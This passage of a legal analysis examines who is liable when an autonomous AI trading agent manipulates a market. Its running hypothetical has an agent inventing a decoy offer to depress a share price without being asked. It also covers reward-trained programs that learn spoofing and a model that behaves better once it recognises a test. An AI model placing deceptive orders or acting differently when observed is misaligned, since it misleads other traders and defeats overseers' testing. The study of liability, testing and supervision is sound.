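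A tester could replay the trading agent's afternoon in a simulator and add a seller who has promised to supply all 20,000 shares at $9.98. An agent that made its offer only to lower the price would no longer need to make it, while one that hoped to sell 10,000 shares at $10.03 still would. If the agent made the offer in 40 of 100 ordinary replays but in only 2 of 100 with the promised seller, it would be hard to argue that the agent had wanted to sell. The tester should change the market data and avoid mentioning decoys or manipulation, because a model that recognized the subject might behave better than it had that afternoon.

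Scopino, who worked at the CFTC, compared the agency's task to that of the bounty hunter in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, who identifies androids by measuring their reactions to disturbing statements. A replay also tests reactions. It partly addresses the black box problem, because investigators can learn what a decision depended on without understanding how the model made it. But a replay can't show that any person shared the agent's purpose.

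### What the designers intended

The remaining premise is that an agent can manipulate a market even though no person meant it to. Simulations of trading programs that learn from reward support this premise. Its main weakness is that it may stop being true as people learn what the agent does. A developer chooses the agent's objective and decides when to release it, and clients decide whether to keep using it. Each of these choices can be evidence of a person's intent.

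For older software, courts have looked mainly at the design. Ashton discusses *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a civil case from Singapore. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed its software to quote extreme prices if it could no longer get market data. About nine months later, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange triggered this response, and the software traded at roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake B2C2 had set out to exploit. Because the program always gave the same output for the same input, the court examined what the programmer had known and intended when writing it, and ruled against Quoine.

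The programmer in that case had chosen the extreme price, but an agent's developer chooses a much more general objective, such as keeping trading costs low, which every honest broker shares. Starkweather and Nelken asked in 2019 who would be responsible if a team's AI model began to spoof "independently of the intended design", and left the question open.

The objective becomes better evidence of intent once the developer has seen its results. Suppose a developer trains an agent to cut costs, watches it place decoys in a simulator, and adds a penalty that stops them. Savings fall by two thirds, roughly as profits did in Byrd's experiment, and the developer removes the penalty. Nobody has explicitly asked for decoys in the way Coscia did, but the developer has compared agents with and without them and chosen the one that uses them because it saves more money.

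Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent also applies to people. Under it, a developer intends the agent's decoys if the product would lose its main selling point without them, but not if the developer would have released the agent just as readily had it never placed them.

### Release after warnings

More often, perhaps, the developer will know that decoys are possible and hope they are rare. Suppose the developer estimates from testing that an agent places a decoy on 1 trading day in 10,000. A client who uses the agent for a year of 250 trading days has about a 2.5% chance that it will place one. If 200,000 clients use it on the same day, the developer can expect around 20 decoys that day. The developer is therefore practically certain that some of its agents will place decoys, although no client has much reason to expect one.

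Whether that makes the developer reckless depends on more than the number of decoys. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". Twenty decoys a day would be hard to justify if a simple check on orders could stop most of them, and easier to justify if the developer had already tried every practical way to prevent them.

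Avoiding tests may not protect a developer, because courts sometimes treat willful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of a fact, as equivalent to knowing it. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray advise financial firms to document what users intend and to audit their algorithms' trading regularly. This is good advice, but an audit that finds decoys also proves that the firm knew about them, so it protects the firm only if the firm acts on the results.

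### Continued use after alerts

Clients learn about their agents mostly by using them. Suppose the broker tells the client on Friday that, on four of the past five days, the agent cancelled a large offer within a minute of finishing its purchases. By the following week, a client who never opened the message is probably negligent, and one who read and understood it but left the agent running is probably reckless.

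A third client asks the agent about the offers, learns that they save about $400 a day, and tells it to carry on. This client now has the purpose the law requires and is using the agent as a tool, much as Coscia used his programs. It should make no difference that the agent thought of the method first.

A court has to judge intent at the time of each order, so the message on Friday can't change what the client intended on Monday. Peterson and Nolette expect the meaning of "knowingly" and "willfully" to shift as jurors become used to agents, so a client who claims not to have known what an agent might do will probably be harder to believe in a few years than in 2026. For now, a client with a new agent and no warnings has a good defense to any charge that requires a purpose. The developer's defense is weaker if the same model has already placed decoys for other clients and the developer has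 heard about it.

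## Who answers for an agent's orders

A prosecutor who can prove that the agent's offer at $10.03 was a decoy must still identify who is legally responsible for it. People are responsible for the orders they place themselves. To hold anyone else responsible, a prosecutor or regulator needs a rule that makes one party responsible for another's actions. Judges and lawmakers developed most of these rules for employees and accomplices, who are people and can break the law themselves.

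### Rules for answering for someone else

| Route | What the accused must have known or intended | Must someone else have broken the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Employer liability | Nothing, because the employee's state of mind counts as the employer's | Yes, an employee acting within the job |
| Commodity Exchange Act 2(a)(1)(B) | Nothing | Yes, a person acting for the accused |
| Control-person liability | Lack of good faith, or inducing the violation | Yes, a person the accused controls |
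| Aiding and abetting | Knowledge of the violation and intent to help it succeed (in SEC civil cases, recklessness is enough) | Yes |
| Conspiracy | Agreement with another person to commit the crime | No, but there must be a second conspirator |
| Causing an act, 18 U.S.C. 2(b) | The intent that the crime itself requires | No |

An employer answers for what employees do within their jobs, even if no manager knew. Prosecutors can also charge a company with an employee's crime if the employee acted at least partly for the company's benefit. JPMorgan paid $920 million in 2020 to settle with prosecutors and regulators over spoofing by its traders. Section 2(a)(1)(B) of the Commodity Exchange Act sets a similar rule for futures, covering any "agent, or other person acting for" somebody else. Courts treat this liability as strict, so choosing and supervising the trader carefully is no defense.

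Neither rule fits software well. In this branch of law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act for someone else. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that American courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. Orders placed by software are therefore the client's own, but this does not establish the client's intent. As a result, a client may not be liable for decoy orders placed by software, even though the client would be liable if a hired human futures trader placed the same orders.

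Control-person liability applies to people with power over a violator, such as the owner of a trading firm. Under section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, they are liable unless they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. The Commodity Exchange Act has a similar provision, but the CFTC must prove bad faith or knowing inducement. Both provisions concern control over a person, while a client controls an agent only in the everyday sense of being able to switch it off.

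Aiding and abetting requires more knowledge. Hartman's *Will "Aiding and Abetting" Claims Extend the Net of Spoofing Liability?* explains the test from *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a Supreme Court case about a man accused of helping with an armed drug deal. A helper must take an active step to further the crime, intend to make it easier, and know what the crime involves early enough to walk away. Rosemond could therefore be convicted of aiding the armed crime only if he knew about the gun in advance. The Seventh Circuit applies much the same test under the Commodity Exchange Act.

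The knowledge must also concern the particular violation. In *Braman v. The CME Group* (2015), traders accused futures exchanges of helping high-frequency firms spoof. The federal court in Chicago dismissed the claim because the traders alleged only that the exchanges knew about high-frequency trading, which is legal.

A conspiracy is an agreement between at least two people to commit a crime, and they can be guilty even if the crime never happens. A client who instructs software has not made an agreement with another person. The client could still conspire with the developer, or the developer's engineers could conspire with each other.

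Section 2(b) of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if that person or another performed it directly. The person who performs the act can be innocent, such as an assistant who unknowingly mails a fraudulent invoice for someone else. The Commodity Exchange Act has a matching provision for the CFTC's civil cases. Prosecutors may not need section 2(b) against a client who deliberately uses an agent to spoof. The jury convicted Coscia of spoofing as the trader, although his programs placed the decoy orders.

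### The programmer who worked for Sarao

The best-known attempt to hold a developer responsible for a client's spoofing involved Jitesh Thakkar. His small Illinois company, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote custom trading software. Navinder Sarao, the layering trader from the "flash crash" case, contacted Thakkar in October 2011. Sarao wanted a program that would place orders automatically as the price of S&P 500 futures moved, with an option called "Back of Book".

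The option exploited the way the exchange ranked orders. Increasing the size of an order sent it to the back of the queue at its price. Suppose Sarao had bid for 300 contracts and other traders then placed bids behind his. The software would reduce his bid to 299 and raise it to 300 again, which put it behind theirs. If somebody filled part of the order, the software immediately cancelled the rest. Sarao could therefore display a large order close to the market price with little risk of trading.

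In emails quoted in the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2018), Sarao asked for both features. He also wrote that constant changes of one contract had "started to look a little strange", so he wanted the software to react only when someone placed an order of more than about 20 contracts. Thakkar sent a first version in November 2011. In January 2012 he prepared an agreement that priced the work at $24,200, and in it he noted that Sarao "doesn't want to be hit on the join orders", meaning Sarao did not want those orders to fill.

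Prosecutors charged Thakkar in 2018 with one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar* dates the two spoofing counts to February 25 and March 8, 2013. Thakkar had not traded on either day, so the prosecution argued that he had aided and abetted Sarao. According to Hartman, nobody had used aiding and abetting laws in a spoofing case before.

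The trial in April 2019 was mostly about what Thakkar knew. The defense said that he was a programmer, not a trader, and had passed Sarao's specifications to his staff. According to Perkins Coie, he argued that he and Sarao had never met in person and that Edge received no share of the trading profits. Thakkar also argued that the software had legitimate uses, such as imitating "fill and kill" orders, which trade whatever they can immediately and cancel the rest. This could explain why the software cancelled an order after a partial fill. It doesn't explain well why the software moved the order to the back of the queue, because someone who wants to trade immediately has no reason to wait behind everybody else.

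Sarao testified for the prosecution under his plea agreement, but he did not say that he had told Thakkar about the spoofing. He considered Thakkar knowledgeable about trading and thought Thakkar should have "put two and two together". Hartman calls this shaky support for the charge. It is evidence of what Thakkar should have realized, but helping someone carelessly does not make a person an accomplice.

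Prosecutors also pointed to Thakkar's participation in a CFTC subcommittee on high-frequency trading that discussed spoofing. But according to the CFTC's complaint, he began participating in March 2012, four months after he delivered the first version of the software. His participation is therefore better evidence of what he knew during his later work on the software, which the CFTC alleged continued until 2015.

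Judge Robert Gettleman acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy partway through the trial. Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) attributes this to a lack of evidence that Thakkar had any agreement with Sarao. The judge let the other counts go to the jury but called the case "thin", according to Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*. He also refused to instruct jurors on willful blindness, which would have made a conviction easier. Thakkar's lawyer compared him to someone who sells a phone that a customer later uses in a drug deal. The jury deadlocked ten to two in favor of acquittal, and the government dropped the case two weeks later.

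The phone comparison was too generous to Thakkar, because phone sellers don't usually build a phone to one buyer's specifications, with features that mainly help with drug deals. But the jury's difficulty is understandable, since nobody could identify a time when Sarao had explained the plan.

The CFTC continued its own lawsuit, in which it had to prove only that its allegations were more likely true than not, and settled in 2020. *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar* (Rosen, 2020) reports that the agency agreed to drop its claims against Thakkar permanently. Edge agreed to give up its $24,200 fee and pay a $48,400 penalty. It also accepted a two-year ban on programming for traders in CFTC-regulated markets and a permanent ban on selling or possessing the Back of Book software.

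The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) includes a finding that Edge knew Sarao planned to spoof, which Edge neither admitted nor denied. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020) presented the outcome as establishing that companies can be liable for aiding and abetting spoofing. A settlement is weak support for that claim, because the judge never had to rule on disputed evidence and the findings do not bind any other developer.

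The CFTC has since brought aiding-and-abetting claims against another engineer, Nishad Singh of the failed crypto exchange FTX. Bennett notes in *CFTC Settlement in Singh Matter Highlights Cooperation Credit* that the case ended in April 2026 without a civil penalty because Singh had cooperated. The case concerned fraud at Singh's own company, so it offers little guidance on liability for selling software to strangers.

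### Bots that traded on a client's orders

Prosecutors had much less trouble with two crypto firms that ran manipulative software themselves. Gotbit called itself a market-maker and sold trading volume to companies that issued crypto tokens. Its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, wrote code that traded a token back and forth between accounts the firm controlled. These wash trades made the token look popular, which helped it get listed on a widely used price website and on larger exchanges.

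The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm "Gotbit" and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation* describes wash trades worth millions of dollars between 2018 and 2024, for which clients paid Gotbit tens of millions. Gotbit's founder, Andriunin, described the wash-trading code in a 2019 interview, and staff explained to prospective clients how using several accounts helped avoid detection. Andriunin pleaded guilty to wire fraud and conspiracy, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced him to eight months in prison. Gotbit forfeited about $23 million and had to shut down. Prosecutors separately charged leaders of two of its client companies, Saitama and Robo Inu.

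Investigators posing as a client asked CLS Global, a firm in the United Arab Emirates, for help with the trading volume of NexFundAI, a token they had created. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, an employee explained on a video call that the firm's algorithm "basically does self-trades" from several crypto wallets so that nobody would notice. CLS Global pleaded guilty. The Justice Department's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"* gives the sentence as $428,059 in fines and seized crypto, plus three years' probation during which the firm could not take part in US crypto markets. The SEC (2025) also obtained a civil judgment against it.

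These cases raised few hard questions about attribution. The clients asked for false volume, and the firms knowingly ran bots to produce it. Both sides had the necessary intent, so it did not matter that software chose the individual trades.

Suppose a client of an AI platform makes the same request, typing "make this token look busy," and an agent starts trading the token between two wallets. The client is in the same position as Gotbit's customers. But the platform's staff may never have read the instruction, and the software that processed it cannot be an accomplice. The platform would be in Gotbit's position only if someone there knew what the client wanted and let the trading continue.

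### Tailored tools and general models

Edge made one tool for one trader, who explained how each feature should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI make models that write letters, debug software and, for a small share of their users, trade stocks. A model maker may know that some user will ask its model for help with manipulation, but that knowledge is much closer to what the exchanges in *Braman* knew than to what the CFTC accused Thakkar of knowing.

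The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico argued that American gun makers had aided illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers when they knew some dealers sold to traffickers. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, reasoning that a manufacturer does not ordinarily become an accomplice by knowing that some customers will misuse its product and doing too little to stop them. A model maker could rely on this reasoning unless it had encouraged manipulation or given a particular manipulator special help.

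Most developers of trading agents fall between Edge and a model maker. They know that the agent will trade and choose its standing instructions and tools, but they usually know little about each client's plans. A single feature can change their position. The agent that Robinhood gave its employees could load other companies' "skill packs", which add data, tools or instructions. A pack with instructions to display large offers while buying, and to withdraw them at the first partial fill, would work much like Back of Book. Its author would find it hard to claim ignorance, even without having met any users.

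Edge initially offered Sarao a lower price in return for the right to sell its software to other traders. Edge would have known less about each of those buyers. But an unusual feature can itself be evidence of how the seller expected buyers to use it, and a general model doesn't provide that kind of evidence.

A model maker can lose some of this protection by doing custom work. If a trading firm asks it to train a version of the model on the firm's own order data, and the maker's engineers see that the savings come from decoy orders, they know far more about that client than about the public. If they deliver the model anyway, their position is worse than Thakkar's, because there is no question that they understood what the client was doing.

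### A client who hides the purpose

Suppose the client moves 10,000 shares into the agent's account and tells the agent to offer them at $10.03. The client then buys 20,000 shares by hand through another account, and at two o'clock tells the agent to cancel the offer. The agent has only placed and withdrawn an offer when asked. It may be able to see the purchases in the other account, but it has no particular reason to look.

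This is the easiest case. The client intended to mislead other traders and chose both the order and the cancellation, so the client is liable as the trader. The client would still be liable if a human had placed the order without knowing the plan. Phillips had a banker in Singapore sell the dollars for him, and Koch had a broker buy the bank stocks.

The developer, the model maker and the broker are not accomplices, because they did not know what the client was doing. That could change if the client explained the plan in a message and someone at one of those companies read it. If only the model processed the message, it would mainly serve prosecutors as the client's written admission.

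### A method the client never asked for

In the original example, the client asks only for cheap shares, and the agent comes up with the decoy. If the agent were an employee and the client a company, the company would clearly be liable, because the employee would have committed an offense while doing the job and for the company's benefit.

Most routes to holding the client liable require another person who broke the law. The agent is software, so there is no guilty employee, controlled person or conspirator, and nobody for the client to have aided. Section 2(b) does not apply either, because the client did not willfully cause a deceptive order. Until the client learns about the decoys, American law probably has no manipulation charge that fits. The client may even keep the $400. The SEC can sometimes recover illegal profits from an innocent recipient, but it first has to show that somebody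 else broke the law.

The law could close this gap by treating the agent as the client's employee and holding the client strictly liable for its decoy orders. The client chose to use the agent and gets the savings, and liability would encourage clients to choose more carefully. But ordinary clients have little ability to choose well, because they can't inspect the model and one account produces too few trades to reveal a pattern. The developer can run thousands of simulated trading sessions before release. Strict liability would probably prevent more decoy orders if it fell on the developer, but existing rules place it on the person for whom the trader acts, which is the client.

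European and British regulators need these routes less, because Article 12 does not depend on purpose. A regulator could argue that the client placed the order through the agent and is therefore responsible for the signal. The client's innocence would then mainly affect the size of the fine.

### A developer that knows

Suppose the developer has seen the agent place decoys in tests and releases it anyway. The usual basis for holding the developer liable, aiding and abetting, is unavailable because it requires a violation by someone else, and a client who knows nothing about the decoys has not committed one. This is true even in the SEC's civil cases, where the helper need only have been reckless, because the helper must still have helped another person who broke the law.

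If the developer kept the decoys because they make trading with the product cheaper, prosecutors have a good argument under section 2(b) that its staff used unsuspecting clients and their software to carry out a fraud. The staff could also have conspired with each other. The wire fraud statute would suit such a case because the defendant need not be the trader or personally receive the money.

A developer is harder to charge if it does not want the decoys but releases the agent before fixing the problem, knowing that some will occur. "Willfully causes" seems to require more than accepting a risk. The SEC might argue, as a new theory, that releasing the agent was itself a reckless use of a deceptive device under Rule 10b-5, which covers people who act "directly or indirectly". The developer could reply that it supplied software and never placed an order, but this reply is weaker if the agent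 runs on the developer's own servers.

Once a client learns about the decoys and tells the agent to carry on, there is a violation that the developer could have aided. A criminal case would still require that the developer knew about that client's conduct, or something close to it. An engineer who reads the client's messages and leaves the account running is in serious legal trouble, while one who knows only that a few clients out of 200,000 probably behave this way is closer to the position of the gun makers.

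The developer may be safer from an aiding charge when every client is innocent than when some are guilty, which is slightly perverse. Rules about testing and supervision can avoid this by making liability depend on what the developer or broker did, whether or not any client is guilty.

### Knowledge in separate places

The last case is probably the most realistic. The client knows that the shares were bought at unusually low prices. The broker sees an offer of 10,000 shares that disappears after each purchase, but doesn't see the client's instruction. The developer remembers a few decoy orders from testing and believes an update fixed the problem. The model maker's servers briefly hold a note in which the agent proposes to "show supply", but nobody there reads it. Together these facts would make a strong case, but no one knows enough of them to be guilty.

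Courts can sometimes attribute the combined knowledge of employees to their company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let jurors add together what different employees knew when deciding whether the bank had knowingly failed to report large cash withdrawals. Later courts have been more reluctant to find intent to defraud by combining the states of mind of several innocent employees. Neither approach helps when the knowledge is spread among separate companies and a client, because it can't all be attributed to a single defendant.

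Willful blindness is the other possible way around the problem. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) that willful blindness requires believing a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding learning it. A model maker that leaves customer messages unread for privacy reasons doesn't meet that test. A broker might, if its staff suspected that orders were decoys and asked the developer to stop sending the agent's notes.

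The problem is smaller when the agent runs inside the broker's own app, because the broker can hold the instruction, the agent's notes and the orders in its own systems. One of Robinhood's stated reasons for logging its employee tests was "compliance monitoring". A stored log doesn't give the broker knowledge until a person reads it or receives a software alert about it. But a company that has all the evidence, and a stated purpose for collecting it, will have difficulty explaining why nobody reviewed it.

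Sharing information can also create liability. If the broker sends the developer a list of suspicious episodes, the developer can no longer treat the problem as fixed. This gives companies some reason not to ask each other questions. A legal duty to investigate would counteract that incentive.

### What a contract can change

Companies that offer trading agents have tried to assign responsibility in advance. Robinhood makes its employee testers answer for unintended manipulation. The customer terms in its *Put institutional power to work* don't mention manipulation, but under them customers "assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". In early November 2026, Robinhood's *Disclosure Library* listed dozens of documents but no separate customer agreement for trading agents. A clause on manipulation could still appear in the general customer agreement, which Robinhood updated on September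 30, the day after it announced its own agents.

The library does list an agreement for Cortex, a different Robinhood assistant. An earlier version of the *Cortex Agreement* promised that no transaction would happen without the customer's "explicit confirmation and approval". It is much more reasonable to hold customers responsible for orders they confirmed than for orders they never saw.

Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, read Robinhood's customer terms as suggesting that the user is responsible even for criminal violations by the AI. That may be what Robinhood wants, but a contract can't make the client guilty of an offense. If a statute requires an intent to deceive, the prosecutor must prove it, and a customer's acceptance of the terms doesn't prove that intent. The same lawyers expect developers, platforms and users to dispute responsibility, as people did for years over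 crypto software.

The contract does not protect Robinhood from a regulator such as the SEC either, because the SEC never agreed to it. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed a federal agency to sue an employer even though the employee had agreed to arbitrate disputes, because the agency was not a party to that agreement. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act also voids any contract term that binds a person "to waive compliance" with the Act or its rules. A broker therefore can't use its customer terms to waive its own duties, including the duty to supervise.

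Between the two parties, the terms can determine who bears an ordinary trading loss, and they make it harder for a customer to sue over the agent buying the wrong stock. They may also require one party to repay the other's legal costs, although courts limit this. In *Globus v. Law Research Service* (1969), the Second Circuit refused to let a securities firm that knew of a misleading statement pass its liability on to the company whose shares it had sold.

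The terms can also be evidence of who controlled the trading, but a court will compare them with what happened. According to Roberts, Robinhood says that acting on an agent's suggestions, or letting it act, is like asking the internet or a friend. The comparison works reasonably well for suggestions, but a friend who places the orders does more than advise, and would be personally liable for knowingly placing decoy orders.

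Robinhood's clause for employee testers might even help a regulator, because in it the company concedes that the agent may manipulate the market while nobody is watching. Under *Braman*, such a general warning would not prove that Robinhood knew about any particular decoy, but it would make it hard for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen one.

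## Duties and proposals that do not depend on intent

A regulator can punish a broker for poor supervision without proving that the agent, the client or the developer meant to manipulate the market. Brokers must check orders, look for suspicious patterns and investigate what they find, and a case about these duties depends on the quality of the broker's controls. But the duties fall mostly on brokers, and some of them work much better against mistakes than against decoy orders.

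### Checks before an order reaches the market

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, or market access rule, dates from 2010. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. They must have pre-trade checks, controls that can reject an order before it reaches the market, to stop:

- orders that would take a customer over a preset credit or capital limit
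- orders with a price or size that looks like a mistake, and accidental duplicates
- orders for securities that the customer may not trade
- orders from anyone without permission to use the system

The first enforcement case under the rule involved a malfunction, not manipulation. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large trading firm, turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check of outgoing orders against incoming customer orders, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty in 2013.

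Brokers must keep their risk controls under their "direct and exclusive control". In 2014 Wedbush Securities paid $2.44 million and admitted that it had left important settings to the trading firms that used its connection to the market. A broker therefore can't rely on a spending cap inside someone else's trading agent.

The agent's offer of 10,000 shares at $10.03 would probably pass all of these checks. The client owns the shares, the price is close to the market, and the size is plausible for an account holding 30,000. The rule also requires the broker to send its surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades, but a successful decoy is cancelled without trading, so the broker will notice it only by reviewing cancelled orders too.

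### Patterns that need no motive

Most of the rules on looking for such patterns come from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American brokers under the SEC. Its Rule 3110 requires every firm to have a supervisory system that suits its business. One part of the rule requires firms to review trades for signs of manipulation and to investigate promptly, but it applies to the accounts of the firm and its staff, so on its own it would not cover a client's agent.

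In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA (2025) criticized firms for failing to monitor customers' trading for layering, spoofing and wash trades. Some firms reviewed too short a period to see a pattern, or never compared trading by different customers. Others had not reconsidered their alert thresholds after their business or customer base changed.

Letting agents trade is that kind of change. A broker that set its alerts for people trading by hand might get thousands of warnings about agents that innocently cancel and replace their bids. If it raises the thresholds to stop these warnings, it may also miss the decoys. Comparing customers also matters more, because clients who have never met may be using the same model.

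FINRA's Rule 5210 forbids a firm from publishing a quotation unless it believes the quotation is genuine. Belief is a state of mind, but this rule is easier to enforce than a ban on intentional deception because the firm needs a reason to trust the order. A broker that has seen an agent withdraw the same offer on ten afternoons would struggle to explain why it believed the offer was genuine on the eleventh.

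The rule also has a supplement that describes layering without mentioning purpose at all. FINRA explained it to firms in 2017. It prohibits a frequent pattern with four steps:

1. Somebody places several limit orders on one side of the market, at different prices.
2. The level of supply or demand then changes.
3. The same party places orders on the other side, and these fill.
4. The party cancels the first group of orders.

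Exchanges such as Nasdaq have similar rules, which also forbid brokers to "facilitate" the pattern. If the agent offered 3,000 shares at $10.03, 3,000 at $10.04 and 4,000 at $10.05 on most afternoons, and cancelled the offers each time it finished buying, its trading would fit the description regardless of intent. The agent in the example does not fit it because it made one offer at one price on one day. The supplement therefore avoids the problem of intent only by leaving out small or occasional schemes, which may be the only kind a single retail account ever produces.

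### What FINRA tells firms about algorithms and AI

FINRA's Notice 15-09, from 2015, recommends ways to supervise trading algorithms. These include testing software away from the live market, introducing a new strategy at a small scale, being able to switch it off quickly, and having compliance staff talk to the programmers. These are suggestions, but a firm that ignored all of them would have trouble showing that its supervision was reasonable.

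People at a brokerage who are mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm must register with FINRA and pass an exam on trading rules. This probably applies to an engineer who builds a trading agent at a broker. Engineers at the company that made the model do not have to register, although the model may have more influence over which orders the agent places.

FINRA's Notice 24-09 (2024) reminded firms that existing rules apply to generative AI whether they build it or buy it. Its oversight report for 2026 repeated that FINRA's rules are "intended to be technologically neutral", and was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warned that agents may exceed their authority and that a long chain of reasoning can be hard to trace. A badly designed reward, it added, could lead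 an agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets, as happened in Byrd's simulations.

FINRA suggested that firms consider how to track an agent's decisions, where a person should review them, and how to restrict what the agent can do. It said its report created no new legal requirements. The passage concerns firms that use AI in their own business, so it applies fairly naturally to an agent a broker offers in its app, but less clearly to one that a customer connects from outside.

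### European and British rules

European law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer program decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement, so trading by an autonomous agent would qualify. Regulation 2017/589 sets out what an investment firm must do if it trades this way.

| Requirement | Consequence for a firm running an agent |
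|---|---|
| Testing before release | The firm must check that the agent does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading |
| Limited first use | The firm must cap the number of instruments, the orders and the positions when it starts using the agent |
| Pre-trade limits | The firm must block orders that exceed set prices, values or quantities, and limit how many messages the agent sends |
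| Real-time monitoring | Alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event |
| Kill function | The firm must be able to cancel all of the agent's unfilled orders immediately |
| Surveillance | The firm must look for manipulation in all trading through its systems, including its clients' trading |
| Yearly review | The firm must reassess its algorithms and controls |

The firm remains fully responsible even if it buys the software from someone else. The kill function is stricter than the pause button in Robinhood's employee test, which left existing orders in the market. A decoy order left there would keep misleading people after the client paused the agent.

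Testing is the hardest requirement to apply to a language model, which may respond differently each time it is given the same situation. A firm could reasonably say that it tested the agent 5,000 times and found no decoys, but if the true rate were one decoy in 10,000 days of trading, the firm would have about a 61% chance of getting that result.

The regulation is harder to apply when a retail customer connects an outside agent, because the broker may not be the one doing the algorithmic trading. Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation fills much of this gap by requiring anyone who professionally arranges or executes trades to detect and report suspicious orders, including cancelled ones, no matter what produced them.

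In a May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) said that management remains responsible for a firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. Britain kept a version of Regulation 2017/589 after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI.

Some British officials expect the controls to change even if the principles don't. Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called human review unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading and spoke instead of kill switches and circuit breakers. That is right for agents trading in milliseconds, but a client could easily review one 10,000-share offer during an afternoon. The client might still not recognize the offer as a decoy.

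### When traders used someone else's access

Regulators have punished firms for layering by people who traded through their systems. Avalon FA, which a New York jury held liable for layering in 2019, reached the American market through a broker, Lek Securities. The SEC also sued Lek Securities and its chief executive, Samuel Lek, alleging that they kept giving Avalon access despite repeated warnings from regulators and loosened the broker's layering controls after Avalon complained. Lek Securities settled shortly before the trial for about $1.5 million.

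The SEC's case rested largely on aiding and abetting, so the SEC had to show that Avalon had broken the law. FINRA and several exchanges brought their own cases, which included charges over failures of supervision and market-access controls. They could have brought those charges even if Avalon's traders had been software.

Swift Trade, a Canadian firm, gave dealers in offices around the world the money and systems to trade. In 2007, some of them layered shares on the London Stock Exchange indirectly, by ordering contracts that tracked a share's price from brokers whose systems automatically placed matching orders on the exchange. Britain's regulator fined Swift Trade £8 million. The firm argued that it had not ordered any shares, but a tribunal and then the Court of Appeal rejected its challenge in 2013. By the same logic, an order that someone places through an automated intermediary is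 still their order.

Its American affiliate, Biremis, is a closer comparison for a broker with agents on its platform. The SEC said in 2012 that Biremis and its two founders had ignored warning signs of layering by overseas day traders. It charged them with failing to supervise, which did not require showing that they wanted the layering to happen. The founders accepted industry bars and paid $250,000 each.

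This charge has a gap because the statute punishes a failure to supervise "another person" who commits a violation, and an autonomous trading agent is not a person. The SEC would do better to rely on the market access rule, and FINRA on Rule 3110, because both apply to inadequate controls whether or not anyone else broke the law.

### Brokers that say they do not supervise

Even if Robinhood is right that it does not supervise the agents customers connect, it still has to monitor the orders those agents place. Brokers have to monitor their customers' trading, and that duty has never required them to supervise how customers make their decisions.

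A broker might object that the client is not its employee, that it did not recommend the agent, and that it cannot see the client's instructions. These points affect what reasonable supervision would involve. The broker probably doesn't have to test another company's model, and it can't review a conversation held in another company's app. But even without the instructions, it can see that an account sold nothing, bought 20,000 shares and then withdrew a large offer.

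American brokers also have to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury under the Bank Secrecy Act. The duty covers transactions a broker has reason to suspect, so a firm can't avoid it by declining to look. A report doesn't directly help the people who sold at the lower price, but it may start an investigation.

The market access rule is less certain to apply to the retail broker. If the broker sends its orders to another firm instead of directly to an exchange, that firm may be responsible for the pre-trade checks. The second firm sees orders from many brokers' customers and probably can't tell which ones came from agents. The retail broker can identify the account and sometimes knows that an agent controls it, so it can spot a pattern much more easily.

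### Developers that might count as brokers

The developer of an outside agent has none of these duties unless it is a regulated firm, but it might become one without intending to. American law defines a broker as anyone in the business of "effecting securities transactions for the account of others". Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) concludes that someone who develops or operates a tool for placing other people's trades could fall within that definition, depending on what the tool does.

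Under the usual approach, it matters how the company earns its money, so a developer that takes a fee on each trade looks more like a broker than one that charges $20 a month for a general assistant. LexBlog considers the question unsettled for firms that license or integrate trading software, and especially hard when a firm creates both the software and the pathway to the market. If an agent's output counts as advice, it is also unclear whether the investment adviser would be the developer, the platform or a firm licensing the tool.

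Registration would solve much of the problem of intent, because a registered developer would need supervisory procedures and could be held responsible if they were inadequate. But it would be a poor fit for the developer of a general-purpose model that only occasionally trades shares. A narrower rule could apply to companies that give an agent tools specifically for placing orders, or that market it for trading.

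### Relying more on recklessness

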